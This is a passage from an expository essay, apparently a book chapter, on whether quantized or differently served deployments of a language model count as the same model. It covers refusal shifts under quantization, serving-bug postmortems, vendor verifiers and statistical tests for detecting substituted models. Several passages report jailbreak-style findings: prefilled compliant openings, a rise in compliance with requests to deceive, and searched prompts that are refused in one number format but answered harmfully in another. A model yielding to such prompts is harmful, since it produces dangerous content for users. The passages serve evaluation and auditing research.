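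Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found a similar split in Qwen3-4B. At 4 bits, its score for following instructions fell by one point, to 82 per cent, but it complied with 54 per cent of requests to deceive, up from 43 per cent. Each figure is based on 300 prompts, with another model grading the answers, so the increase in compliance with requests to deceive is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

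Quantization doesn't always weaken refusals. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models of 3 to 4 billion weights. On 400 prompts designed to get round a model's training, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 per cent at 16 bits and 34.8 per cent at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it was not simply safer. Qwen2.5-3B did worse after quantization in another test, where the researcher wrote the first few tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. An automatic judge found harmful content in 18.0 per cent of the original's replies and 24.2 per cent of the copy's. The third model showed no clear change in either test.

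These shifts could be a general reaction to any disturbance of the weights, or they could depend on the particular errors that rounding made. To test this, Kaya built copies with artificial errors of the same size. Copies with the real errors in shuffled order, or with random noise, behaved much like the originals on average. When the real errors were given the opposite sign, so that 0.23 in the toy example would become 0.26 instead of 0.20, the estimated shift reversed direction for both models, though neither reversal was statistically clear by itself. In a copy of Llama with errors half as large, the compliance rate was already 5.8 percentage points lower, even though the probabilities the copy gave to ordinary text had hardly changed.

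A result for one 4-bit copy is weak evidence about another. Kaya found no significant shift in either model with Q4_K_M. With GPTQ, Kaya's copy of Llama-3.2-3B had a compliance rate 5.2 percentage points lower on the 400 prompts, but Kadadekar's copy of the same model had a refusal rate 21 percentage points lower on harmful requests. The two studies used different prompts as well as different copies. Someone who knew only that a copy was "Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ, 4-bit" could not have predicted the direction of the change.

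Kaya's 8-bit copies received a different label from the original on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts in the test with prewritten openings, but the overall rates stayed about the same. An evaluator could probably use the original's results to estimate how often such a copy gives harmful replies, but could not use them to identify which prompts produce those replies.

### Two formats with 16 bits

Two copies can use different number formats without either format being a reduced version of the other. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 is less precise and covers a far wider range of values.

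Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the probabilities that language models give to each whole number when asked for a random one. Some models ran both on an NVIDIA GPU in BF16, using CUDA, and on an Apple computer in FP16, using Metal. The most probable number was the same on both machines in 3,575 of 3,715 combinations of model, range and settings, or 96.2 per cent. The median total variation distance between the two machines' distributions was 0.0167, so more than half of the combinations would meet a tolerance of 0.02, but in a tenth of them the distance was above 0.07. Chip, software and format all changed together, so the differences can't be attributed to the format alone. The comparison also leaves out three versions of Google's Gemma 3 that returned no valid probabilities on the Apple machine, for reasons Ansari did not diagnose.

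Ordinary prompts may miss the largest differences between formats. In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for prompts that a model refuses in one format and answers harmfully in another. Even between BF16 and FP16, the search succeeded for most of 50 harmful requests, while undirected searches succeeded for at most 8 per cent. This shows that such prompts exist, which matters if somebody is looking for them, but not how often a user would come across one.

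### A model released at 4 bits

Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, differs from the earlier examples because its original is the lower-precision version. According to *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, the company used quantization-aware training in the last phase of training and quantized the weights of the mixture-of-experts parts to 4-bit integers (INT4). All the benchmark scores it published come from the INT4 version.

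You can't tell from a file's format how coarse its numbers are. Suppose an operator's chips handle BF16 better than INT4. The operator could multiply every stored integer by its scale and save the results as a BF16 file, almost four times as large. This file would be the derived copy, even though its precision would be higher than that of Moonshot AI's file. It would contain no more information, and the conversion might even add small rounding errors. Kaya tested the same kind of conversion by unpacking 4-bit weights into BF16 files, and found that the first token of the reply matched the 4-bit copy's on at least 99.5 per cent of prompts and that the changes in refusal remained.

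Quantization-aware training keeps a more precise copy of the weights inside the company. The article *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the training steps used low-precision arithmetic while the software maintained the weights in full precision. But the training adjusted those weights to work after rounding. Without rounding, they would form a model that nobody had trained for use and whose scores nobody had published. If the original is whatever the developer released and evaluated, it is the INT4 version.

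The word "lossless" is harder to interpret for Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot AI's model card on Hugging Face, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, describes the model's doubling of speed as lossless, which implies a comparison with a slower, higher-precision version. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* (2025) repeats the description above a table of benchmark results, all at INT4. The table shows how well the released model performs, but not whether choosing INT4 made it worse.

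A newer model, Kimi K3, comes in MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* is a third party's conversion of most of its weights to INT4, with 8-bit activations. Both formats use 4 bits per weight, so bit count doesn't show which version is the original. The conversion still requires rounding, because MXFP4's values are closer together near zero (0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6), whereas INT4's are evenly spaced. It would take 25 evenly spaced values to include all of MXFP4's, and INT4 has 16. The converted model scored within two standard errors of Moonshot AI's published results on all four benchmarks tested.

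### An implementation or a new model?

On one view, a quantized copy is a less exact implementation of the original model. Wang and colleagues take this view for testing, and treat one set of weights in two formats as separate implementations that ought to agree. One argument for this view is that even a "full-precision" file is usually a rounded copy, because developers commonly keep weights in FP32 during training and publish them in BF16.

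Evaluators who hold this view need a reference model and a tolerance for how far a copy may differ from it. A copy outside the tolerance counts as a bad implementation. The tolerance has to cover every property they report, because a copy can be nearly as accurate as the reference and still answer requests that the reference refuses. Evaluators also have to say when a copy is too coarse to count as the model at all. *Kimi K2 Thinking GGUF* offers eight copies of that model, from 4.5 bits per weight down to 1.8. Each is a little coarser than the last, and there is no obvious point at which they stop being Kimi K2 Thinking.

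The other view is that quantization creates a new model derived from the old one. Blagojevich and Sunderland come close to this view when they distinguish a defective server that gives inconsistent outputs from a quantized copy that somebody changed on purpose to save memory. Kaya likewise writes that the chat models on phones and laptops are usually not the ones that were evaluated. Evaluators who accept this view can't apply the original model's results to a copy. They need to identify each copy by its quantization method, group size, calibration data and number of bits, and test it separately. The eight copies of Kimi K2 Thinking would therefore need eight more evaluations.

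This view is hard to defend for engines that round weights as they load them. One operator can give such an engine A's 16-bit file and have it convert the weights to FP8 in memory. Another can download a file already converted to FP8 by the same rule. Both deployments then use the same weights. Calling only the second a new model distinguishes the deployments by their files, which is little help to an evaluator interested in behaviour. Calling both new models is more consistent, but it means that changing a setting can create a new model. It is then hard to explain why changing the engine does not, since that altered 156 of Clef's answers, compared with 264 for 8-bit quantization.

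Whichever view they hold, careful evaluators would compare the copy with the released model on the property in question. The two views differ over what to assume when nobody has made that comparison. If B is an implementation of A's model, A's score applies to B until someone finds a discrepancy, whereas if B is a new model, it has no score until someone measures one. The evidence favours the first assumption for the average score of an 8-bit copy such as B on short questions. It favours the second for the refusals of a 4-bit copy, which can increase or decrease substantially.

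## Correct and faulty implementations, and who sets the reference

If deployment B scores lower than A, B may be running a different model, or it may be running the same model badly. B's operator rounded the weights on purpose and wouldn't call the result a fault. If the operator had also installed the wrong chat template by mistake, that could have lowered the score just as much.

An operator can replace a template in minutes, and if B's score then rises to A's level, B was already running the right model. Evaluators should remeasure a score that came from the wrong template, but they can accept one from rounded weights as a fair result for those weights.

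Calling an implementation faulty assumes a standard of correctness. For a model, that standard could be exact arithmetic, the developer's published code, a written specification, or the developer's own service.

### Four candidates for the standard

Exact arithmetic is the least arbitrary of these references, and it settles disputes about rounding. The exact sum of 256, 1, 1 and 1 is 259, so the three kernels that returned 256, 258 and 260 were wrong by 3, 1 and 1. But someone has to supply the formula first, and many serious faults are in the formula.

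Many models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, to keep track of word order. It rotates pairs of numbers in a vector, each by an angle that depends on the token's position. Some programs pair each number with its neighbour, while others pair each number in the first half with its counterpart in the second half. Rotating only the first pair of (1, 2, 3, 4) by 90 degrees gives (−2, 1, 3, 4) if neighbours are paired and (−3, 2, 1, 4) if the halves are. Both results are arithmetically exact, so which one is correct for a given model depends on how its developer trained it.

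Published code shows which implementation is correct, unless the code itself is wrong. In November 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek announced that its demonstration code for the model V3.2-Exp had used the wrong RoPE layout in one module, which could make the model perform worse. The attention layers needed the layout that pairs neighbouring values, but the indexer, which selects the earlier tokens to attend to, needed the other layout. Anyone using this code as the reference would have judged a correct engine faulty. According to BestHub's *Why DeepSeek‑V3.2‑Exp Lost Performance and How a Simple RoPE Fix Restored It*, the model had passed only 12.5 per cent of the tasks in a retrieval test with very long texts, against 81.25 per cent for its predecessor. The predecessor is a different model, so the fault may not explain the whole gap.

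Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many engineers treat as the reference, has had faults too. The settings file of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, has an option that controls whether the attention layers scale their scores. Zhan and colleagues found that Transformers silently ignored this option when it used certain attention kernels, and so did vLLM. The two engines could therefore agree with each other and both be wrong, because neither followed the written setting.

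A written specification can correct code in this way, but only on the points it covers. Nobody writes down every choice that affects an answer, such as how to break a tie between two logits or what to do with an empty message. A running service has no such gaps, because it has to do something with every request. Customers also know the developer's own service, and the published scores usually describe it. But that service changes and sometimes breaks, which is a weakness in a standard.

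### Three faults in Claude's own service

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why Claude models gave worse answers in August and early September of that year. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. Its "strict equivalence standards" for these implementations are meant to give users responses of the same quality on all three. The standards concern how the implementations behave rather than whether they match bit for bit, and Anthropic does not say how much difference it allows.

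One fault was in the routing. From 5 August, some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a coming context window of a million tokens. (The context window is the longest text a model can take in.) At first this affected 0.8 per cent of requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers sent more short requests to the long-context servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16 per cent. Routing was also "sticky", so a user's follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted.

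Those servers may have worked correctly on the long requests they were meant for. The fault was in sending them short requests, so an engineer who examined a single server might have found nothing wrong with it.

Another fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic installed a wrong configuration on its TPU servers. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some answers to English questions had Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

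The third fault came from a mismatch in precision. Claude's software computes the probabilities of the next token in BF16, but the TPU's vector processor is built for FP32, so the compiler, which translates the software into instructions for the chip, converts some operations to FP32 to save time. Two operations that should agree on the most probable token can then disagree. In a simplified example, one operation records the top score as 12.46 in FP32, and another searches for that score in a list rounded to BF16, where the same token has 12.4375. The search finds no match, so the most probable token is left out. The error came from using FP32 for only some of the operations, even though FP32 is more precise than BF16.

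In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU implementation sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix the problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a worse bug. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the software used an approximate method, which can misjudge the least likely candidates without much harm. But for certain batch sizes and model configurations, a compiler bug made the method return completely wrong results. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. In this case, engineers could check the output against a reference, because the same code returned correct results on ordinary processors.

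Anthropic then switched to an exact method. It warned that this might slightly change which tokens were included near the sampling cut-off, and that a few users might want to readjust their settings. The repair also changed the output distribution a little, though nobody would call that a malfunction.

### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. These checks did not detect the problems users were reporting. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so an answer with one bad token can still end up correct.

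An average score can also hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose misrouting lowered accuracy on the affected requests by 20 percentage points. The average would fall by 0.16 points when 0.8 per cent of requests were misrouted, and by 3.2 points at the peak of 16 per cent. On a benchmark of 500 questions with a score near 78 per cent, the standard error is about 1.9 points, so even a 3.2-point drop would be hard to distinguish from chance in a single run. An evaluation that bypassed the production router couldn't have detected the misrouting. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and has developed other evaluations that distinguish working implementations from broken ones more reliably.

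User complaints were also hard to interpret. Each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, so together they looked like random deterioration. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

The episode shows a problem with using the developer's service as the standard. Customers could also reach Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, where the output corruption and the compiler bug did not occur. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. In the last days of August, both platforms were closer to what Anthropic intended than its own service was. If the standard is whatever the developer's service does today, that service can never be faulty, so the standard has to be the service as it worked on a particular date or as the developer meant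 it to work.

### Faults and choices

OpenAI later investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported several small causes and no single large one. Evaluations on each type of hardware gave slightly worse results on some older machines, which the company removed. A bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose from, made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. The team also found that its software was adding two extra line breaks around the description of the available tools. It concluded that these did not affect performance, so this was a difference between implementations but hardly a malfunction.

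In March and April 2026 users complained about Claude Code again. This time, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the programming interface and the inference layer beneath it were unaffected, and the causes were three changes to the product built on top:

- In early March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times. After complaints, it reversed the change in April.
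- In late March, it began to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the software repeat this on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful.
- In mid-April, it added an instruction to the system prompt to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations included one on which performance fell by 3 per cent, and Anthropic removed the line.

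Only the repeated clearing was a plain malfunction, since nobody had intended the software to do it. The lower effort setting worked as designed, though Anthropic later called it the wrong trade-off. The prompt instruction was deliberate but had an unexpected effect. Users noticed much the same thing each time, that Claude had become worse. Telling a fault from a choice requires knowing what the operator meant the system to do.

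### Kimi K2 on vLLM

When the developer and the operator are different organisations, their intentions can conflict. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is an engineer's account of running Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2 on the vLLM engine. The engineer wanted to match Moonshot AI's own service at tool calls, which are structured requests the model writes to have a program do something, such as search the web. The test used 4,000 prompts.

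| Service | Tool calls attempted | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,286 | 1,286 | 0 |
| Moonshot AI Turbo | 1,301 | 1,301 | 0 |
| vLLM before repair | 248 | 218 | 30 |
| vLLM after repair | 1,325 | 1,007 | 318 |

(For the repaired version, the account also gives 971 valid calls and 316 errors, without explaining the discrepancy.)

The biggest fault was that the prompt didn't end with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. The chat template adds this marker only if the engine passes it a certain parameter. For security reasons, vLLM passes only parameters that a template function explicitly lists. Moonshot AI's function accepted this one through a catch-all argument instead, so vLLM dropped it without warning.

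A subtler fault affected conversations in which an earlier message contained a tool call but no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty item. The template was written to handle text, so it printed the list into the prompt, including its brackets.

The last fault was in the parser, the part of vLLM that reads tool calls out of the model's answer. Moonshot AI specifies that each call has an identifier such as "functions.search:2". If the conversation already contained identifiers in another style, the model sometimes imitated them and wrote "search:2". The parser required the dot, so it discarded the whole call.

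The number of valid calls rose more than fourfold, although nobody had changed the weights. By the test of repair, the first deployment was running the right model badly. It is harder to say who was at fault, because vLLM's rule about parameters was a deliberate security measure, Moonshot AI's template was legitimate code that worked elsewhere, and the two failed only in combination. Moonshot AI solved most of the problem by changing its template, and the engineer also proposed changes to vLLM.

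Whether the remaining 318 errors count as faults in vLLM depends on the choice of standard. The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that the current request didn't offer, such as one from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot AI's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which allows only tokens that fit the tools on offer. The service also renames old identifiers before passing them to the model. vLLM was still faulty if the standard is Moonshot AI's service. But it may have correctly computed the function that the weights define, in which case the invented tool calls were the model's own mistakes.

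### The developer's service as the yardstick

Moonshot AI had published this test to help customers compare the companies that host Kimi K2. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* extended the test to a reasoning model. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 in 2026, it added a broader set of checks, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many odd benchmark scores had come from wrong sampling settings, but that differences between Moonshot AI's own service and other hosts were also widespread. The company wants users to be able to tell "model capability defects" from "engineering implementation deviations", meaning a weak model from a badly served one.

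| Check | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | A host that doesn't enforce the required settings, such as temperature |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | Gross faults in image handling, within five minutes |
| MMMU Pro (questions about images) | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Cache bugs and damage from quantization that appear only in long answers |
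| K2VV ToolCall | Tool calls at the wrong moments or in an invalid format |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | Failures in long tasks with many steps |

A host has to pass the pre-verification before the other checks begin. The complete set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot AI has published everything except the programming test, which needs a special environment to run.

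The checks target faults that operators have run into. A cache bug that damages only the end of a long answer would not show up on short questions, so the mathematics test allows answers of up to 98,304 tokens. Tool calls have a separate test because a single invalid call may ruin a fifty-step task.

Moonshot AI's own service is the reference throughout. Hosts can compare their results with its scores of 91.0 on OCRBench, 98.4 on AIME 2025 and 78.8 on the image questions. For tool calls, the verifier measures how often a host's deployment makes a call on the same prompts as Moonshot AI's service did. Agreement with the service therefore counts as correct, even on prompts where a call might not be needed. On the earlier test, the service's own two versions made 1,286 and 1,301 calls, so they must have disagreed on at least 15 prompts, and even a faultless host could not expect a perfect score.

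Using Moonshot AI's own service as the reference is practical because the service already exists, anyone can query it, and comparing against it covers templates and parsers as well as arithmetic. But any fault in the service would become part of the standard, and a host that avoided the fault would look worse. Moonshot AI also sells access to the same models as the hosts it grades, which is a reason for someone else to run the checks too. All six checks concern settings and abilities, so a host whose quantized copy had stopped refusing dangerous requests could pass them all.

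### Comparing the calculations themselves

The verifier sees only what a deployment returns, but someone who has the code of two engines can use Emerge, a program from Zhan and colleagues that sorts operations into classes, to compare the calculations directly. Suppose Transformers and vLLM both multiply an input *x* = (1, 2) by a matrix and add *b* = (1, 0). Transformers stores the matrix with the rows (1, 3) and (2, 4) and uses an operation called `addmm`. vLLM stores it with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and uses `linear`, which swaps rows and columns before multiplying, so both engines get (6, 11).

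1. **Align the inputs.** Emerge matches *x* with *x* and *b* with *b*. The matrices differ, so it tries out rearrangements (swapping axes, joining, splitting and reshaping) until it finds that swapping rows and columns turns one into the other.
2. **Merge equal nodes.** Operations of the same kind with equal inputs join one class, but `addmm` and `linear` have different names.
3. **Find a candidate.** Emerge has run both engines on a real input and kept the intermediate values. Both operations produced (6, 11), so they may be equivalent, but one match could be a coincidence.
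4. **Synthesize a rule.** Emerge traces both operations back to values that they share and replaces these with variables. The resulting rule is that `addmm(b, a, c)` equals `linear(a, transpose(c), b)` for any *a*, *b* and *c* of suitable shape. It makes no mention of where *a* came from, so Emerge can use it again in later layers.
5. **Validate the rule.** Emerge checks the rule with its solver or with random tests. Some rules need a condition. Cutting a row of numbers into pieces of 512 is the same as cutting it into three equal parts only if the row has 1,536 numbers.
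6. **Merge and recompute.** Emerge puts the two operations in one class, keeps one of their values, and recomputes what depends on it. Both engines then continue from the same numbers, which should keep earlier rounding differences from piling up.

If the final outputs never end up in the same class, Emerge reports the earliest mismatch it can't explain.

Zhan and colleagues tested Emerge on 13 known bugs from Transformers and vLLM. It detected ten and identified the exact operation responsible for six. TTrace, a tool that compares intermediate values with those of a trusted reference, detected seven. Emerge also found eight new issues, all of which developers confirmed. In one, vLLM had left out a step that the first Qwen model applies to long inputs. With default settings, the omission affects only inputs longer than the model's basic context length, so a benchmark of short questions would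 never reveal it.

Two of the three missed bugs were in code branches that the test inputs did not trigger. An equivalence result from Emerge covers only the paths the engines took, which is a serious limitation for mixture-of-experts models, where the path depends on the input. The third bug was in weight loading, which happens before the calculation Emerge records.

The verdict "equivalent" is weaker than a mathematical proof in other ways, too. For correct pairs of implementations from five model families, Emerge used 86 rules, counting a rule again for each model that needed it. The solver proved 64 of them. The other 22, including the toy rule above and those for the attention kernels, were checked only with random tests. Zhan and colleagues saw no wrong result from such a rule, but a kernel that fails only on rare inputs could pass these tests.

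Emerge's default tolerance of 0.01 matters most for inputs and weights, because Emerge can merge these when their values match, without validating a rule. The largest rounding error in the earlier 8-bit example was about 0.003, so Emerge might well treat B's rounded weights as equivalent to A's. That may be acceptable for finding mistakes in code, which is Emerge's purpose, but "equivalent" would then not mean that A and B have the same weights.

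Emerge compares the network's calculation, from tokens to scores, so most of the faults described so far lie outside its scope. Chat templates, tool-call parsers, sampling and routing come before or after that calculation, and a compiler bug like Anthropic's would be in the layer below it. The Kimi K2 deployment that made 218 valid calls could still have had a perfect result from Emerge.

### What agreement between independent implementations proves

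An older method, which covers more of the system, is to write a second implementation from scratch and check whether the two agree. Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, did this for training instead of serving. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 168,574 medical questions and answers, once with PyTorch and once with their own framework, numbat, which shares no code with PyTorch. Both implementations followed the same written specification.

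They compared the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't trained on. Before training, the two implementations gave the same loss to six decimal places. Over 42 measurements during training, their losses differed by 0.134 per cent on average and by at most 0.316 per cent.

Getting to that point exposed 17 faults that had gone unnoticed while there was only one implementation to test. The worst was a template fault, in which the software laid out the training conversations in a generic format instead of the one Qwen3 was built for. This raised the loss by 0.15, about 500 times the 0.0003 change from correcting two arithmetic faults. Tran and Dang warn against reading too much into a single comparison, but Kimi K2's troubles on vLLM also came from text handling rather than arithmetic.

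Such agreement is good evidence against coding errors, since a mistyped formula in one of the two frameworks would probably have made the losses diverge. It doesn't prove that the trained models compute the same function, because models with equal average losses or benchmark scores can still disagree on individual texts. Tran and Dang acknowledge this, and also that they have no baseline. They did not repeat the training on one framework with different random seeds, so we can't tell whether 0.134 per cent is more or less than the ordinary variation between runs.

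The number of implementations is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. Tran and Dang also controlled numbat from six programming languages. All six used the same code for the arithmetic, so their agreement tested the arithmetic only once, though it did test other parts of the system. Go can move a task from one processor thread to another partway through. Because numbat kept an important setting separately for each thread, a calculation could begin with the setting on and continue with it off. Neither of the first two languages could have revealed this fault. Tran and Dang recommend choosing a second implementation for how it differs from the first.

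Separate authors can also make the same mistake. Tran and Dang cite a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that independently written programs do not fail independently. DeepSeek's RoPE fault may be a recent case. BestHub reports that switching between SGLang and vLLM did not fix the model's poor results, as one would expect if both engines had followed the same faulty demonstration code. Their agreement would then be evidence only of a common source.

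The easiest useful check for an operator like B's is to compare the exact tokens that reach the network. Tran and Dang recommend doing this for a handful of examples, and the engineer who repaired Kimi K2 on vLLM calls these tokens the ultimate ground truth for subtle faults. Comparing them with correctly formatted prompts would have exposed both of Kimi K2's template faults before anyone ran a benchmark.

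## Testing sameness from outputs alone

A customer of deployment B can't see its tokens, code or weights, but can send it prompts and read the answers. If the customer can also query A, or run the published weights on rented chips, they can send the same prompts to both. A few different answers don't prove that the models differ, because a deployment that samples its tokens can answer the same prompt differently each time. The customer has to find out whether B's answers differ from A's by more than A's differ from one another.

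### Comparing two samples

Statisticians do this with a two-sample test. The null hypothesis here is that A and B have the same output distribution. The tester measures how far apart the two samples are and calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below a limit set in advance, often 5 per cent, the tester rejects the null hypothesis. With a 5 per cent limit, two identical deployments will cause a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference.

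Gao and colleagues designed a test of this kind for language models, with P_A(y, x) = P_B(y, x) across the user's task as its null hypothesis. Counting how often each complete answer occurs would not work, since long answers hardly ever repeat word for word. They use a kernel instead, a function *k* that measures how similar two answers are, and compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 × E[k(a, b)]

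Here *a* and *a*′ are two separate answers from A to the same prompt, *b* and *b*′ are two from B, and E is the average. If the distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. The kernel that worked best counts the positions where both answers have the same token.

Suppose A answers the question about *The Origin of Species* with "By Charles Darwin" and "By Mr Darwin", while B answers with "It was Darwin" and "It was Wallace". Treat each word as one token. A's two answers match in two positions, and so do B's. Of the four pairs with one answer from each deployment, two match only in the last position and two don't match at all, so the average is 0.5 matching positions per pair. The estimated MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

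A permutation test shows whether 3 is unusually large. If the null hypothesis is true, it makes no difference which deployment wrote which answer, so the tester pools the four answers, divides them into two pairs in every possible way, and recomputes the estimate each time. The real division gives 3, and the only two others both give −1.5. An estimate from a small sample can be negative, although the true MMD can't. Only one of the three divisions, the real one, gives a value of at least 3, so the p-value is 1/3, which is no reason to reject the null hypothesis. With ten answers from each deployment there are 92,378 divisions, and a computer tries a random selection of them.

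In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue each of 25 short Wikipedia passages about ten times. They compared original models with quantized or watermarked copies. A watermark is a slight bias in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text. The test's median power was 77.4 per cent, but power varied widely. The test caught the 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B every time. It caught the 8-bit copy in only 8 per cent of trials, hardly more than the rate of false alarms, so an 8-bit deployment like B might well pass.

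The kernel also misses some differences because it compares each position separately. Suppose A says "yes sir" or "no madam" equally often, and B says "yes madam" or "no sir" equally often. Each word is then as common in its position for A as for B, so the MMD is zero even though A and B never give the same answer.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, the addresses at which customers reach a deployment. Nine companies ran the endpoints and claimed that each served one of four Llama models. An endpoint passed if its answers were consistent with Meta's weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Eleven failed. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. These results are now out of date, since hosts change their software often and have moved on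 to other models.

### Watching a service over time

Later researchers turned the one-off audit into continuous monitoring. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends an endpoint 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts. It converts the first token of each answer into a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning, and these lists make up the endpoint's fingerprint. Every few hours the system takes a new fingerprint and compares it with the first one, using a permutation test based on the energy distance. The energy distance has the same structure as the MMD but averages distances instead of similarities.

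Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. Someone who runs 20 tests at the 5 per cent level should expect one even if nothing changes. Leshin and colleagues therefore accumulate the evidence from successive tests with a method designed for continuous monitoring, and report a change only when the total passes a threshold.

They tested the system on their own server, changing one thing at a time. It detected a new model family, a new version, a switch from vLLM to Hugging Face's Transformers library, and a switch from BF16 to INT8, each at the first fingerprint after the change. It took 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It raised no false alarms, though conditions on a private server are much more stable than on a commercial one with thousands of users.

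On commercial services, the monitoring found large differences between hosts of the same model. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's Kimi K2 endpoint registered as a change, while Moonshot AI's own endpoint showed none all month. In December, the system reported a change at another host, Parasail, whose staff confirmed switching hardware providers after a machine failed. A hardware switch may not harm customers, and the fingerprint can't show whether the changed outputs are worse.

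*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect very small changes with fewer samples. The method uses border inputs, which are prompts where the two most likely tokens are almost tied. Suppose two tokens have exactly equal logits and a change in the weights moves them 0.05 apart. At temperature 1, the leading token's probability rises from 50 to 51 per cent, which would take thousands of samples to notice. At temperature 0.01, it rises from 50 to 99 per cent, so a handful of samples is enough. If one token had been far ahead from the start, the output at low temperature would not have changed.

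To find border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues send many random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. This worked on most of the 131 endpoints they tried, and it costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable methods. But the top candidate tokens are nearly tied at a border input, so adding the same numbers in a different order can also change the output. A new chip can therefore change the output as much as new weights can.

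Other features of the output are less sensitive to such details. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model calls in a given situation, because small changes to the prompt rarely alter that choice. It told the two models apart in all 630 pairs of checkpoints tested.

### Unofficial services

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs. These services resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer it, and do not document where they send requests. Zhang and colleagues found 17 of these services used across 187 research papers. They then tested eight models on each of three popular services between September and December 2025, for a total of 24 endpoints.

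Zhang and colleagues mainly used LLMmap, a tool that sends an endpoint a set of chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (46 per cent), the nearest match was a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the advertised model, but their answers were unusually different from that model's. To measure the error rates, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the first three in 3 per cent of trials and missed the substitutes in 5 per cent. Gao and colleagues' test had a similar rate of false alarms but missed the substitutes in 19 per cent of trials.

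At those rates, about one of 24 endpoints serving the advertised model would fail the test by mistake, so chance can't explain all 11 failures. The individual matches are less certain. Two of the 11 endpoints matched a larger and more expensive relative of the advertised model, which a reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to substitute. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, yet they scored only 2 to 8 points below the official service on competition mathematics. A model that small is very unlikely to score that high. LLMmap may have misidentified the substitute, or the resellers may have sent only some requests to GLM-4-9B.

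A service that matched the claimed model could still perform very differently from the official one. All three resellers matched Gemini 2.5 Flash when they claimed to serve it, but each scored about 37 per cent on a set of medical examination questions, while the official service scored 84 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut short. If so, the weights were the same, but anyone who used these services to measure the model's medical knowledge would have greatly underestimated it.

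### Comparing tokens with a trusted run

Someone who has the weights could ask a host for greedy decoding and compare the output with that of a local run. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this with two small models and 100 prompts, and the hosted texts never exactly matched the local ones. This is to be expected, since a single different token can change all the text after it.

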